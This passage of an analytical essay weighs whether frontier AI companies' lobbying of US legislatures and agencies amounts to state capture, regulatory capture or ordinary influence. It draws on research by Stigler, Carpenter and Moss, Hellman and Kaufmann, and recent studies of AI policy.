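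The AI Now Institute, a think tank that wants AI to serve the public interest, published an introduction to an interview with its co-executive director, Sarah West. The introduction says the government and the biggest AI firms are making exclusive deals over contracts and land "to keep the power amongst a few players", and that OpenAI, Oracle and Meta are "angling for long-term marriages" with the Trump administration. It doesn't call this state capture. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* comes closer to the term, calling for workers to organise against "AI-enabled capture" of public institutions.

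Marriage is an odd metaphor for capture, because both parties have to agree to it. The administration wants data centres and an American lead in AI, and it may be using the companies as much as they are using it. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (2025) goes further and argues that the state's capture of business is the greater danger to democracy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also treat governments as complicit in what the industry does, but they still call it regulatory capture. So a critic can believe that AI companies and governments have fused without calling it state capture.

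*The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (Dulani, 2026) makes the broadest claim. The article, which the left-wing site Truthout published in October 2026, accuses the industry of planning to "rig every level of government", from state legislatures to Congress. Dulani argues that the unenforceable White House agreement shows political power now sits in Silicon Valley, and also cites record spending on the midterm elections. But much of that money came from cryptocurrency firms, whose most expensive race was for a Senate seat in Alabama, so it tells us little about frontier developers. And if the industry had already captured Washington, it's hard to see why it needed to spend so much on electing friendlier members, though it might have been paying to keep the influence it had.

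### Earlier uses in rich democracies

Researchers, including Kaufmann, have applied the term "state capture" to rich democracies for years, so there is precedent for using it about California or Washington. International IDEA cites a 2022 report by the Australian Democracy Network on how the fossil fuel and arms industries gained significant influence over Australian politics. The report lists six modes of influence: money in politics, lobbying, the movement of staff between business and government, the repurposing of institutions, research and policy-making, and public campaigns.

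AI developers use several of these, including lobbying and election money, but so do their opponents. Any advocacy group that lobbies for an AI safety bill, publishes research and campaigns in public uses three of the six. The list helps identify how an industry seeks influence, but is much less useful for deciding when that influence has become capture.

McCann and colleagues (2021), whose work Kaufmann reviews, estimated each U.S. state's risk of capture by its dominant industries, using 58 indicators that cover campaign finance, lobbying, ethics rules, transparency and other areas. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's book *State Capture* (2019) describes how conservative activists, businesses and wealthy donors reshaped policy through state legislatures, partly by supplying legislators with ready-made bills. The "state" in his title also refers to the U.S. states. The book is a close precedent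 for applying the term to companies that write state laws, but a weaker one for using it in the World Bank's sense.

The term reached a wider American public through commentary on Elon Musk, who spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign and then led an effort to cut the federal government. In *Is Elon Musk taking over the US government?*, Morgenbesser (2025) thought "state capture" described Musk's actions better than "coup" did. Tyler McBrien also applied the term to Musk in *The New York Times*, according to Raw Story's *Not 'run-of-the-mill' corruption*. In Democracy for Sale's *This is what Elon wanted*, an interview about state capture, Dávid-Barrett discussed Musk, Trump and the investor Peter Thiel.

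Shortly after the 2024 election, Ismail's *Is state capture coming to the United States?* assessed the country against Dávid-Barrett's three pillars of state capture. She saw evidence of influence over how laws are made and how the government carries them out, but was less sure that courts and other watchdogs were being disabled. She wrote that lobbying is more transparent than state capture, and that lobbyists have traditionally tried to influence elected officials rather than election results. By the second criterion, a developer that funds a super PAC, rather than only meeting a senator, has moved a step from lobbying towards capture.

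Musk owned a frontier developer, xAI, but his critics objected to the power he held inside the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable position, so his case is an awkward precedent for the rest of the industry. In *Elite Populism and the Ideology of State Capture*, Chipkin and Vidojević stress that politicians sometimes organise the capture. They add a fourth pillar to Dávid-Barrett's three, an ideology that makes improper conduct look righteous. In South Africa, that ideology was the promise to transfer wealth from white-owned to black-owned firms, but the main beneficiaries were Zuma's friends, allies and family. The AI Now piece suggests an American counterpart, in which the largest AI firms justify their position by the need to keep the United States competitive. The comparison is fair, but the firms' argument could be true even though it serves their interests.

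### Courts, elections and the press

An obvious objection is that Russia in the 1990s lacked the institutions that protect California. Hellman and Kaufmann's own findings give this objection some support. At any given pace of economic reform, they found far less capture in countries with more civil liberties, and countries that changed governments more often made more progress. But they were comparing post-communist countries with each other, so the result can't be applied directly to the United States. A South African commentator in Daily Maverick (2025) thought it "foolhardy" to conclude so early in Trump's second term that state capture was under way, but also doubted that American courts were as independent as South Africa's.

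Defenders of the label can answer that if a developer obtains a weak statute, even an honest judge will apply it. Courts protect well against bribery but much less against capture by legal means. The remaining checks are elections and the press, and much of the AI industry's political money goes to elections.

Another answer is that the institutions are getting weaker. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Becoming a Captured State?* compares the United States with South Africa, El Salvador, Sri Lanka and Guatemala. Its warning signs include the reported cut in the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section from 30 attorneys to five, and the loss of about a quarter of the tax service's investigators. But the captors in this comparison are the president, his family and his associates. A government of that kind might favour an AI company one month and punish it the next, so the evidence doesn't easily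 apply to the developers.

### A label for every successful lobby?

International IDEA's definition of state capture requires harm to the public interest. Without that requirement, a definition that counts legal influence might cover a patients' charity that persuades a legislature to fund a drug. But International IDEA's handbook says that people often disagree about what the public interest requires, and that suspicious conduct can be hard to tell from "robust partisan politics". The two sides in AI policy have this same disagreement. A developer that opposes outside audits may sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believe that they would slow useful research.

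A stricter version of the label would work better. International IDEA observes that captors target the rules and institutions that frame the use of power, as well as particular decisions. One could reserve "state capture" for companies that change those rules to protect their future influence. Changing campaign finance laws would then qualify, and preemption might too, since it determines which legislatures may act. Changing SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents would not qualify. The label would be more precise, but it would fit only a small part of what developers lobby for.

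Competition between AI donors may not rule out state capture. Hellman and Kaufmann recommended a competitive "marketplace for political influence" as an antidote to capture, and AI donors do spend against each other. But Kaufmann also gives an example of "competitive capture" from ancient Athens. Around 600 BC, Solon broke the old nobility's monopoly on power by opening public office to any citizen with enough land, but the newcomers were rich too. Rival AI companies that fund opposing candidates could produce much the same result, unless people without that kind of money can also get laws passed, as the three advocacy groups behind SB 53 did in California.

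## The case for calling it regulatory capture

Under the definition in The Alpena News, regulatory capture is something a company does to the people who enforce a law. This idea has a long history. In an 1892 letter quoted by Carpenter and Moss, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the act's commission to "take the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged, so he thought the railroads should use it. In the 1950s the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein built on this idea, also writing about agencies. But the theory of regulatory capture most often cited today is about how industries get their laws in the first place.

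### How an industry gets the law it wants

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler tried to explain how industries acquire the regulation that governs them. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the idea is now very closely associated with him.

Stigler argued that industries want to use the state's power to coerce. A government can pay subsidies, keep new rivals out of a market, hold back substitute products or enforce a fixed price. Established firms usually prefer rules to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who will claim a share of it. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He predicted that any industry with enough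 political power would try to control who may enter it.

This can happen in a democracy because the gains go to a few and the costs fall on many. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings five companies $200 million each. Few households would spend an evening studying the rule to save $10, while each company could spend millions lobbying for it and still keep most of the gain. Elections don't correct this, because voters choose a representative to decide hundreds of questions rather than voting on each one themselves. Stigler adds that a legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten efforts to elect someone more helpful, and couldn't count on the gratitude of everyone who had saved a little.

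In Stigler's theory, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, in exchange for the law it wants. Stigler also guessed that legislative leaders collected much of their reward outside politics, for example when companies hired a congressman's law firm. His theory therefore allows for private gain to officials, which the World Bank's economists treated as the defining feature of state capture when it was illicit, but doesn't depend on it.

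Stigler tested the theory on state limits on truck weight. Every state had them by the early 1930s, and the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had lobbied for some of these limits. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, gave weaker results. As Carpenter and Moss point out, both sets of rules came mostly from legislatures rather than agencies.

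Much of the theory fits frontier AI. A handful of developers have billions of dollars at stake in the rules, while everyone else would share the costs of bad ones. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that an industry captures rules more easily when its technology changes fast, it knows far more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

The label fits less well where the developers face organised opponents, who Stigler thought could delay or block a law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose income AI may threaten. These groups might themselves capture AI rules, for instance by persuading a state to reserve certain work for licensed humans. Carpenter and Moss allow for this, since they use "regulated industry" in their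 definition as shorthand and accept that a labour union or a group of activists could also turn regulation to its own ends.

### Statutes as well as agencies

Later scholars kept legislatures within the concept. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. In the broad sense, special interests capture regulation when they affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy as well as the rules for an industry. In the narrow sense, capture happens when regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. A developer lobbying the California legislature fits only the broad sense.

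Carpenter and Moss's definition falls between the two, since it is limited to regulation but covers both the law and its application. Lodge's review, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (2014), explains that Carpenter, in a later chapter of their book, distinguishes statutory capture, which concerns the law an agency works under, from agency capture, which concerns what the agency then does. Carpenter and Moss regard statutory capture as one of the main ways an industry gets what it wants. They argue that once a legislature has tilted a statute towards an industry, anyone who wants the agency to serve the public will find it very hard to counteract that bias.

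If a developer persuaded New York's legislators to weaken the RAISE Act against the public interest, that could be statutory capture. If it persuaded the Department of Financial Services to write weak rules under the act, that could be agency capture. The first case wouldn't be state capture merely because it involved a legislature. If the developer had secretly paid the legislators, it would be both state capture and regulatory capture, since regulatory capture doesn't depend on how the industry gains influence. Carpenter and Moss count implicit bribes among the mechanisms, along with threats of political or legal retaliation and the slow effect of dealing with the same companies every week.

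Dal Bó's broad sense of regulatory capture would remove the difference in breadth that Hellman and Kaufmann saw between the two concepts. But if regulatory capture includes every case in which a special interest affects what the state does, it includes most of politics, and calling something capture tells us very little. Carpenter and Moss's definition is more useful for AI because it allows for lobbying that isn't capture. It also requires a repeated pattern, so one favourable clause in one statute is weak evidence of capture.

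Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers firms that want fewer rules. Stigler was mostly concerned with industries that used regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened, removed or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

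The mortgage precedent is close to what some AI companies now want from Washington, but the banking agencies acted on their own authority, whereas the main AI proposals would go through Congress. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture, since voters can punish them. The mortgage case would be a closer match if an executive agency set aside California's AI law without a vote in Congress.

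### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof requires a critic to define the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that industry deliberately sought the shift. The standard is hard to meet. The first difficulty is defining the public interest, because Carpenter and Moss don't choose between the views of lasting democratic majorities and an economist's calculation of costs and benefits. The critic has to pick a measure and defend it.

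In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using as a standard the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for agency capture, because one can compare what the agency did with what the law required. It doesn't help with statutory capture, because the suspect law would be judged against itself. A critic of SB 53 therefore needs another standard for what Californians should have got.

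The standard includes its second and third parts because people so often stop at naming the winners. Stigler encouraged this by holding that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from who gained and who lost. But almost any regulation makes someone richer, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed, as the economist Roger Noll warned. The winners may have gained by coincidence, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of a rule that served everyone. Stigler's own truck study has this weakness, since a state with better roads had good reason to allow heavier trucks, whatever the railroads wanted.

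Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case in the cotton industry. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He concluded that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the limits might also have lasted because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public supported them.

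Proof of motive isn't enough either. Almost every company has a motive to bend the rules that govern it, and Olney's letter shows only what one railroad lawyer hoped the commission would do. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter says that generations of researchers have found correlations between what industries want and what governments do, but that few have shown these to be capture. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, the stock example of a captured agency, probably comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action incomplete.

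The standard is hard to meet. For example, SB 53's clause on reporting a loss of control applies only if someone is killed or hurt. To show that this condition is a result of capture, a critic would have to argue that the public is better off hearing about harmless incidents too, and find an earlier draft or a comparable law without the condition. The critic would also need a letter, a meeting or a proposed amendment that connects a developer to the change. Otherwise the condition might have come from a legislator who didn't want to overload a small state office with trivial reports.

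Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. They think this is the lesser error because people allege capture far too freely. The concession matters a lot for AI because most conversations between developers and legislators leave no public record.

### Two studies of AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of records by interviewing people who watch the process. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with AI policy specialists, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States and a few in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry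 can influence policy, invited additions and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | What it looks like in AI policy | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider, for instance by warning that rules would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and lobbying through trade associations | 13 |
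| Academic capture | Funding university research and supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details about models and training data, or publicising only favourable uses | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives because of their expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

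Wei and colleagues report that a majority of interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, or about having none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said developers weren't aiming to keep rivals out because their products weren't yet commercially successful. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is much weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products at very large scale.

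As an example of agenda-setting, some of the experts mentioned the safety policies that developers write for themselves, and feared these would become the model for legislation. The next year California did something close to this in SB 53. The experts look perceptive as a result, but that doesn't make SB 53 a case of capture, and Wei and colleagues themselves say that this sort of agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

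Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the policy was for. Between them they named 14 public-interest goals for regulation, but only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Even well-informed people will struggle to say when a law has departed from its goals if they don't agree on what those goals are.

The counts in the table show how many interviewees thought a channel important, not how much it changed any law. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and the list they supplied may have prompted some of the answers. The figure for donations is the most out of date, because the interviews took place about two years before large sums of AI money started going into the 2026 midterm campaign.

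Birhane and colleagues, at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted cases of "corporate capture", their term for the process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

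The most common cases fell under "narrative capture", in which someone portrays regulation as unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, typically by saying it stifles innovation or is red tape. "Elusion of law" was the next most common category, covering violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Birhane and colleagues also describe lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, political donations, and former policymakers who join AI companies.

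This is good evidence that the industry often argues against regulation in public, but weaker evidence of capture. An argument counts as a case whether or not any official believed it, and some regulation does slow useful work. Carpenter and Moss would accept a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and came from firms' deliberate efforts. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't changed the law or won over the people who enforce it. The choice of events probably affects the findings too, because reporters covering a summit on AI rules will naturally quote people who complain about rules.

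Both studies nevertheless rank persuasion above money. Their methods may favor that result, since arguments are easier to observe than donations or private bargains, but the studies used quite different material. If they are right, frontier developers mostly influence policy by shaping what officials think is sensible. Regulatory capture can describe that kind of influence, but state capture in the World Bank's original sense can't, because persuasion doesn't require anyone to receive anything.

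### Asking for rules

Developers sometimes argue for regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, it proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators check that they had. The evaluators, who might come from METR, a group that tests AI models, would get "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Amodei also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party auditing. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement for evaluators.

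David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accused the companies of trying to "form a cartel" and disputed METR's independence. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...". This echoes Stigler, who thought that firms that wanted to limit competition among themselves would often need the state to enforce the arrangement. Amodei had written that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. Erickson considers this the best evidence for Sacks's case. In his view, the head of a leading firm wants officials involved because competitors who agreed in private on how fast to move would risk breaking antitrust law.

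Amodei's request for help with antitrust law also makes sense if he means what he says. A company that believes AI is advancing dangerously fast loses its place to a less careful rival if it slows down alone. It would need an agreement with its rivals, and the government's permission to make one. So we can't tell from the request whether he wants safety, a cartel or some of each.

Erickson also argues that audits favor large developers. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so a large developer can easily afford one and a startup may not be able to. Legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. Erickson observes that Amodei asked for audits and didn't mention liability.

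Fixed costs do generally weigh more heavily on small companies. A $2 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 million a year, but 0.02% for one that earned $10 billion. The economist Sam Peltzman sees the same effect even in rules that do some good, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is easier for a big established firm than for a small innovator, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, meant to make banks safer, drove many small banks out of business.

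But whether a fixed cost keeps startups out depends on who pays it. An audit requirement with the same revenue threshold as SB 53's framework duty would cost a startup nothing until it had grown large. Erickson has in mind a federal approval process based on model size, which could be worse for a young company borrowing money to train a frontier model. Even then, the audit would cost little compared with the training run.

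Stigler's theory doesn't predict that the largest firms will always do best. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners got allowances equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers looks rather like this treatment of small refiners.

Erickson thinks Meta is the competitor most at risk, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Meta can easily afford an audit, so the fixed costs of auditing don't explain the risk, but a rule restricting the release of open models might. Lobbying for such a rule would be a more convincing sign of capture than a general call for auditing, because the developer would be asking the state to remove a particular rival's product.

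By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the essay was at most an attempt at capture. It is clear evidence that the industry acted, but Congress hadn't changed any policy in response, and the critics would still have to show that outside audits are bad for the public. Wei and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't capture when a company persuades a government to adopt a beneficial policy, even if the company benefits too.

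### Who gains from the charge

Companies also accuse each other of capture because doing so serves their interests. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, and their examples include evidence given by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023. That year the firm also promised money to candidates who shared its view of technology. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator comes to believe that every safety bill is a plot by Anthropic and OpenAI, a firm that wants no bill at all gets its way without having to debate the bill's merits.

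Something similar happened with taxis and ride-hailing in Boston. According to research by Adler (2021), cited by Wei and colleagues, the claim that incumbents had captured the existing rules helped make deregulation look legitimate. The claim may have been partly true, but it was also very convenient for the ride-hailing companies.

A self-interested accusation can still be correct, and Sacks's deserves the same examination as Amodei's proposal. A developer that asks for audits should have to explain why the public needs them and why they should take the form it prefers, and a company or investor that asks for preemption should have to explain why the public would be safer or richer without the state laws. If firms persuaded Congress that captured legislators had written those laws, and Congress then overrode the laws and put little in their place, the override would itself be a good candidate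 for corrosive capture.

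## The case for calling it neither

Frontier developers lobby over AI alongside unions, universities, hospitals and charities, mostly by the same lawful means. On one view, this is how a democracy with competing interests makes its laws, and it is neither state capture nor regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* takes this view of the professions and industries that AI threatens, holding that they have "a legitimate right to advocate for their interests" and that weighing those interests is a political job for legislatures. Developers presumably have the same right.

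### Influence without payment

The World Bank typology's third category, influence, fits this view. *Capture al Estado, capture al día* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann 2001), the Spanish version of their 2000 paper, lists a firm's size, state ownership and regular dealings with officials as possible sources of influence. A developer that sends lobbyists to Sacramento and pays no official privately has influence in this sense, however often it gets its way. Election spending is harder to classify, but the 1999 survey's item on campaign contributions concerned illicit ones, so a lawful donation to a super PAC wouldn't have counted towards state capture.

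The survey also suggests that influence and capture were different strategies. The economists identified influential firms by asking managers how much their firm could affect the content of new laws and rules, without mentioning payments. Of the 343 firms that counted as captors or as influential, only 21 were both. The captors, mostly newer firms, also had poorer access to officials. OpenAI and Anthropic are young too, but they can easily get meetings with senators, which gives them less reason to use bribery.

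Influence can still be harmful. The economists defined it by the absence of a private payment, not by openness. When Hellman and colleagues recommended "more legitimate forms of influence", they implied that other forms were less legitimate. They also wrote that influence, like capture, could impose considerable costs on other firms, although they tested this only for capture. Disclosed lobbying is surely one of the more legitimate forms, because opponents can find out about it and respond.

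Influence can be regulatory capture even without a bribe, so anyone who thinks neither label fits still has to explain why the lobbying isn't regulatory capture.

### Developers against each other

One argument against both terms is that capture requires a shared purpose, which the developers lack. Anthropic's chief executive wants mandatory audits, Andreessen Horowitz has appeared to oppose any regulation, and Meta has an interest in protecting its open models. Some of these companies and investors fund opposing candidates. Bond and McDaniel attribute the midterm fight to "competing visions of what the future should look like".

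Such rivalry can protect the public. A legislator who hears only a proposal's benefits from one developer may hear its drawbacks from another, and if she refuses the first, she may find support from the second. American AI policy doesn't look much like the capture economies Hellman and Kaufmann described, where powerful firms monopolised political influence with very little resistance from "collective interests".

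However, state capture never required a single captor. In the 1999 survey, captors made up 9% of firms in the average country and 24% in Azerbaijan. Hellman and colleagues thought that one powerful monopoly could capture far more of a state than several weaker firms bidding against each other. If so, rivalry reduces capture but doesn't rule it out. The developers' disagreements are good evidence against the claim that "the AI industry" has captured its regulators, but weaker evidence against the claim that one company has captured one rule.

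### Expertise and access

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models have to talk to the people who build them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of some early proposals that used technical thresholds to decide which models to regulate. Developers then began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. A legislator who had asked a developer might have heard about the change in time.

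We can't tell from a record of 40 meetings between a senator's staff and OpenAI whether the bill got worse. It might have got better, or the staff might have listened and changed nothing. Reiss (2014) makes a similar argument about agencies. She thinks that calling a close relationship between industry and regulator "capture" condemns it from the start and so hides its possible benefits.

But dependence on a company's knowledge also makes capture easier, as the *Framework* warns, so contact alone isn't evidence for either side. It would be more useful to know whether the legislators had anyone else to ask and whether they checked what the developer told them.

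### What research on lobbying has found

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found that companies in Washington usually can't rely on money to get the policy they want, although the word "capture" suggests that they can. They thought most accounts of lobbying relied too much on scandals and famous bills, so they took a random sample of what lobbyists work on. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had worked on.

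This produced a list of 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They identified 2,221 advocates and grouped them into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. They then followed the issues for about four years to see who won.

*Lobbying and policy change* found no correlation between the money spent and which side won, according to Endeavors, a university magazine. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns it covered failed to change policy. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy.

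The most likely reason is that rich groups rarely lobby alone. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that most sides contained both rich and poor groups. An AI safety bill could easily put a large developer and a small charity on one side and a venture capital firm and some startups on the other. About 40% of the advocates in the original study were government officials, and few of the officials involved were neutral. A senator who works closely with a developer may therefore have agreed with it before they met.

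The study is a limited guide to AI lobbying. Its interviews ended eight years before the first super PACs, and its sample covers only federal issues, mostly ones that involved Congress, whereas the main American laws on frontier AI come from the states. Money may also still have an effect despite the missing correlation. When both sides spend heavily, their efforts may cancel out, and a side that stopped spending might lose.

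Other research is less reassuring. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's study with one by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They recorded where 30 leading interest groups and ten industries stood on more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls, and found that these positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did. The two findings can both be true, because Baumgartner's team compared organised groups with each other, while Gilens and Page compared them with the public. An industry could lose many of its fights with other lobbies and still have much more influence than ordinary voters.

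Business also seems to do well with federal agencies, which must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on whether these comments matter. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and related work then showed that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. This counts against the idea that lobbying rarely works. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules (2026) found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups' comments and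 then rejected them.

In their own study, from November 2026, Tran and colleagues examined whether businesses use comments on AI policy for "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. They gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they had 2,664 left and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

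Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

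The finding by Tran and colleagues applies to "public comments alone". They say that industry has an enormous advantage in other channels, including lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also couldn't measure what effect the citations had on regulators, partly because many of the proposals haven't yet led to regulation.

Citation counts are also a rough measure of information. A developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and a university can't match that knowledge. Trade associations, which typically represent firms, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the businesses did, so some companies may leave the formal argument to their associations. Many of the businesses in the sample also don't train frontier models.

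### What rivals can agree on

Companies that disagree about most of a bill can still want the same thing from one clause. A limit on legal liability would help any developer that might be sued, whatever its position on audits. A single federal rule could spare all developers from complying with many state laws.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, oversee developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Rival companies could support this for different reasons, one because it wants more oversight and another mainly because it wants fewer lawsuits. The proposal came from a fellow at several policy institutes rather than from a developer, so we can't assume that an idea that suits the companies started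 with them.

When developers agree on a rule, their disagreements over other rules don't protect the public, because none of them has a reason to fund the opposition. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of 98 issues, write that business can get the policies it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents "can't fight every battle". A critic should therefore look most closely at the clauses on which developers agree, and find out who argued against them.

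This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the developers go unopposed. Lawyers who represent injured people have an obvious reason to resist limits on liability, and so do state officials when it comes to preemption. Developers who all support "one federal rule" may also have different aims, if one wants a strict rule and another wants a nearly empty one.

### Proposals that never come up

A company can also get its way by keeping an idea from being proposed. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this argument about power in general in 1962. Suppose developers have told a legislator for years that licensing frontier models would hand the industry to China, and she believes them. She never drafts a licensing bill, so nobody lobbies against one, and a researcher who studies open conflicts finds nothing to record. The specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed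 named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence.

Baumgartner and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They included issues that weren't on any formal government agenda, and they found that most issues fail for lack of attention. But an issue could enter their sample only if a lobbyist was already working on it, so the sample leaves out issues that nobody dared or bothered to raise. They also admitted that a lobbyist with a secret project might have told them about a different one.

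The study's finding that existing policy usually survives gives the objection some support. If that is right, a company that likes the status quo doesn't have to win many fights. When the United States had no laws specifically about frontier models, opponents of regulation had this advantage whether or not they had done anything to earn it. California and New York have since passed such laws. A company that wants Congress to override them is now asking for a change, which the study suggests will be harder than defending existing policy.

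The agenda objection is very hard to disprove. If nobody has proposed a licensing bill, the reason may be that developers discouraged it, that voters don't care or that it's a bad idea. Comparing countries helps a little. If European legislators debate a duty that nobody in Congress mentions, lobbying could explain the difference, but so could Americans wanting different laws. A legislator's account of dropping an idea after a developer warned against it would be better evidence. Without such evidence, the objection shows that research on lobbying is incomplete, but it isn't evidence of capture.

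### Who decides what is legal

The case for calling developers' lobbying "influence" depends on its being legal. But the law may itself be captured, as Hellman and Kaufmann later pointed out. If donors helped write the rules on donations, we learn very little from their compliance. The World Bank's broader definition, which Fiebelkorn defends, avoids this problem, but only by removing the separate category of "influence" that the "neither" view depends on.

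The objection is weaker against AI developers than against older industries. *Citizens United* predates OpenAI and Anthropic, so these two companies benefit from permissive rules on political money but didn't create them. Wealthy donors as a class may have shaped those rules, and the developers may have joined that class, but this applies equally to drug companies, banks and anyone else who spends heavily on elections, so it isn't specific to AI. The objection would be much stronger if developers began lobbying to keep political donations secret or to weaken lobbying disclosure rules.

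## Where the influence falls: drafting, standards or enforcement

If developers mainly influence how rules are made, both labels remain possible. If they mainly influenced enforcement, state capture would be the wrong term in its original sense, because corrupt dealings at that stage count as administrative corruption. Knowing the stage of influence can therefore weaken the case for state capture, but it can't show that the term fits better than regulatory capture.

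Passing a statute doesn't finish the drafting. In Europe, private bodies write much of the detail, and companies' employees sit on their committees.

### How a standard gives the law its meaning

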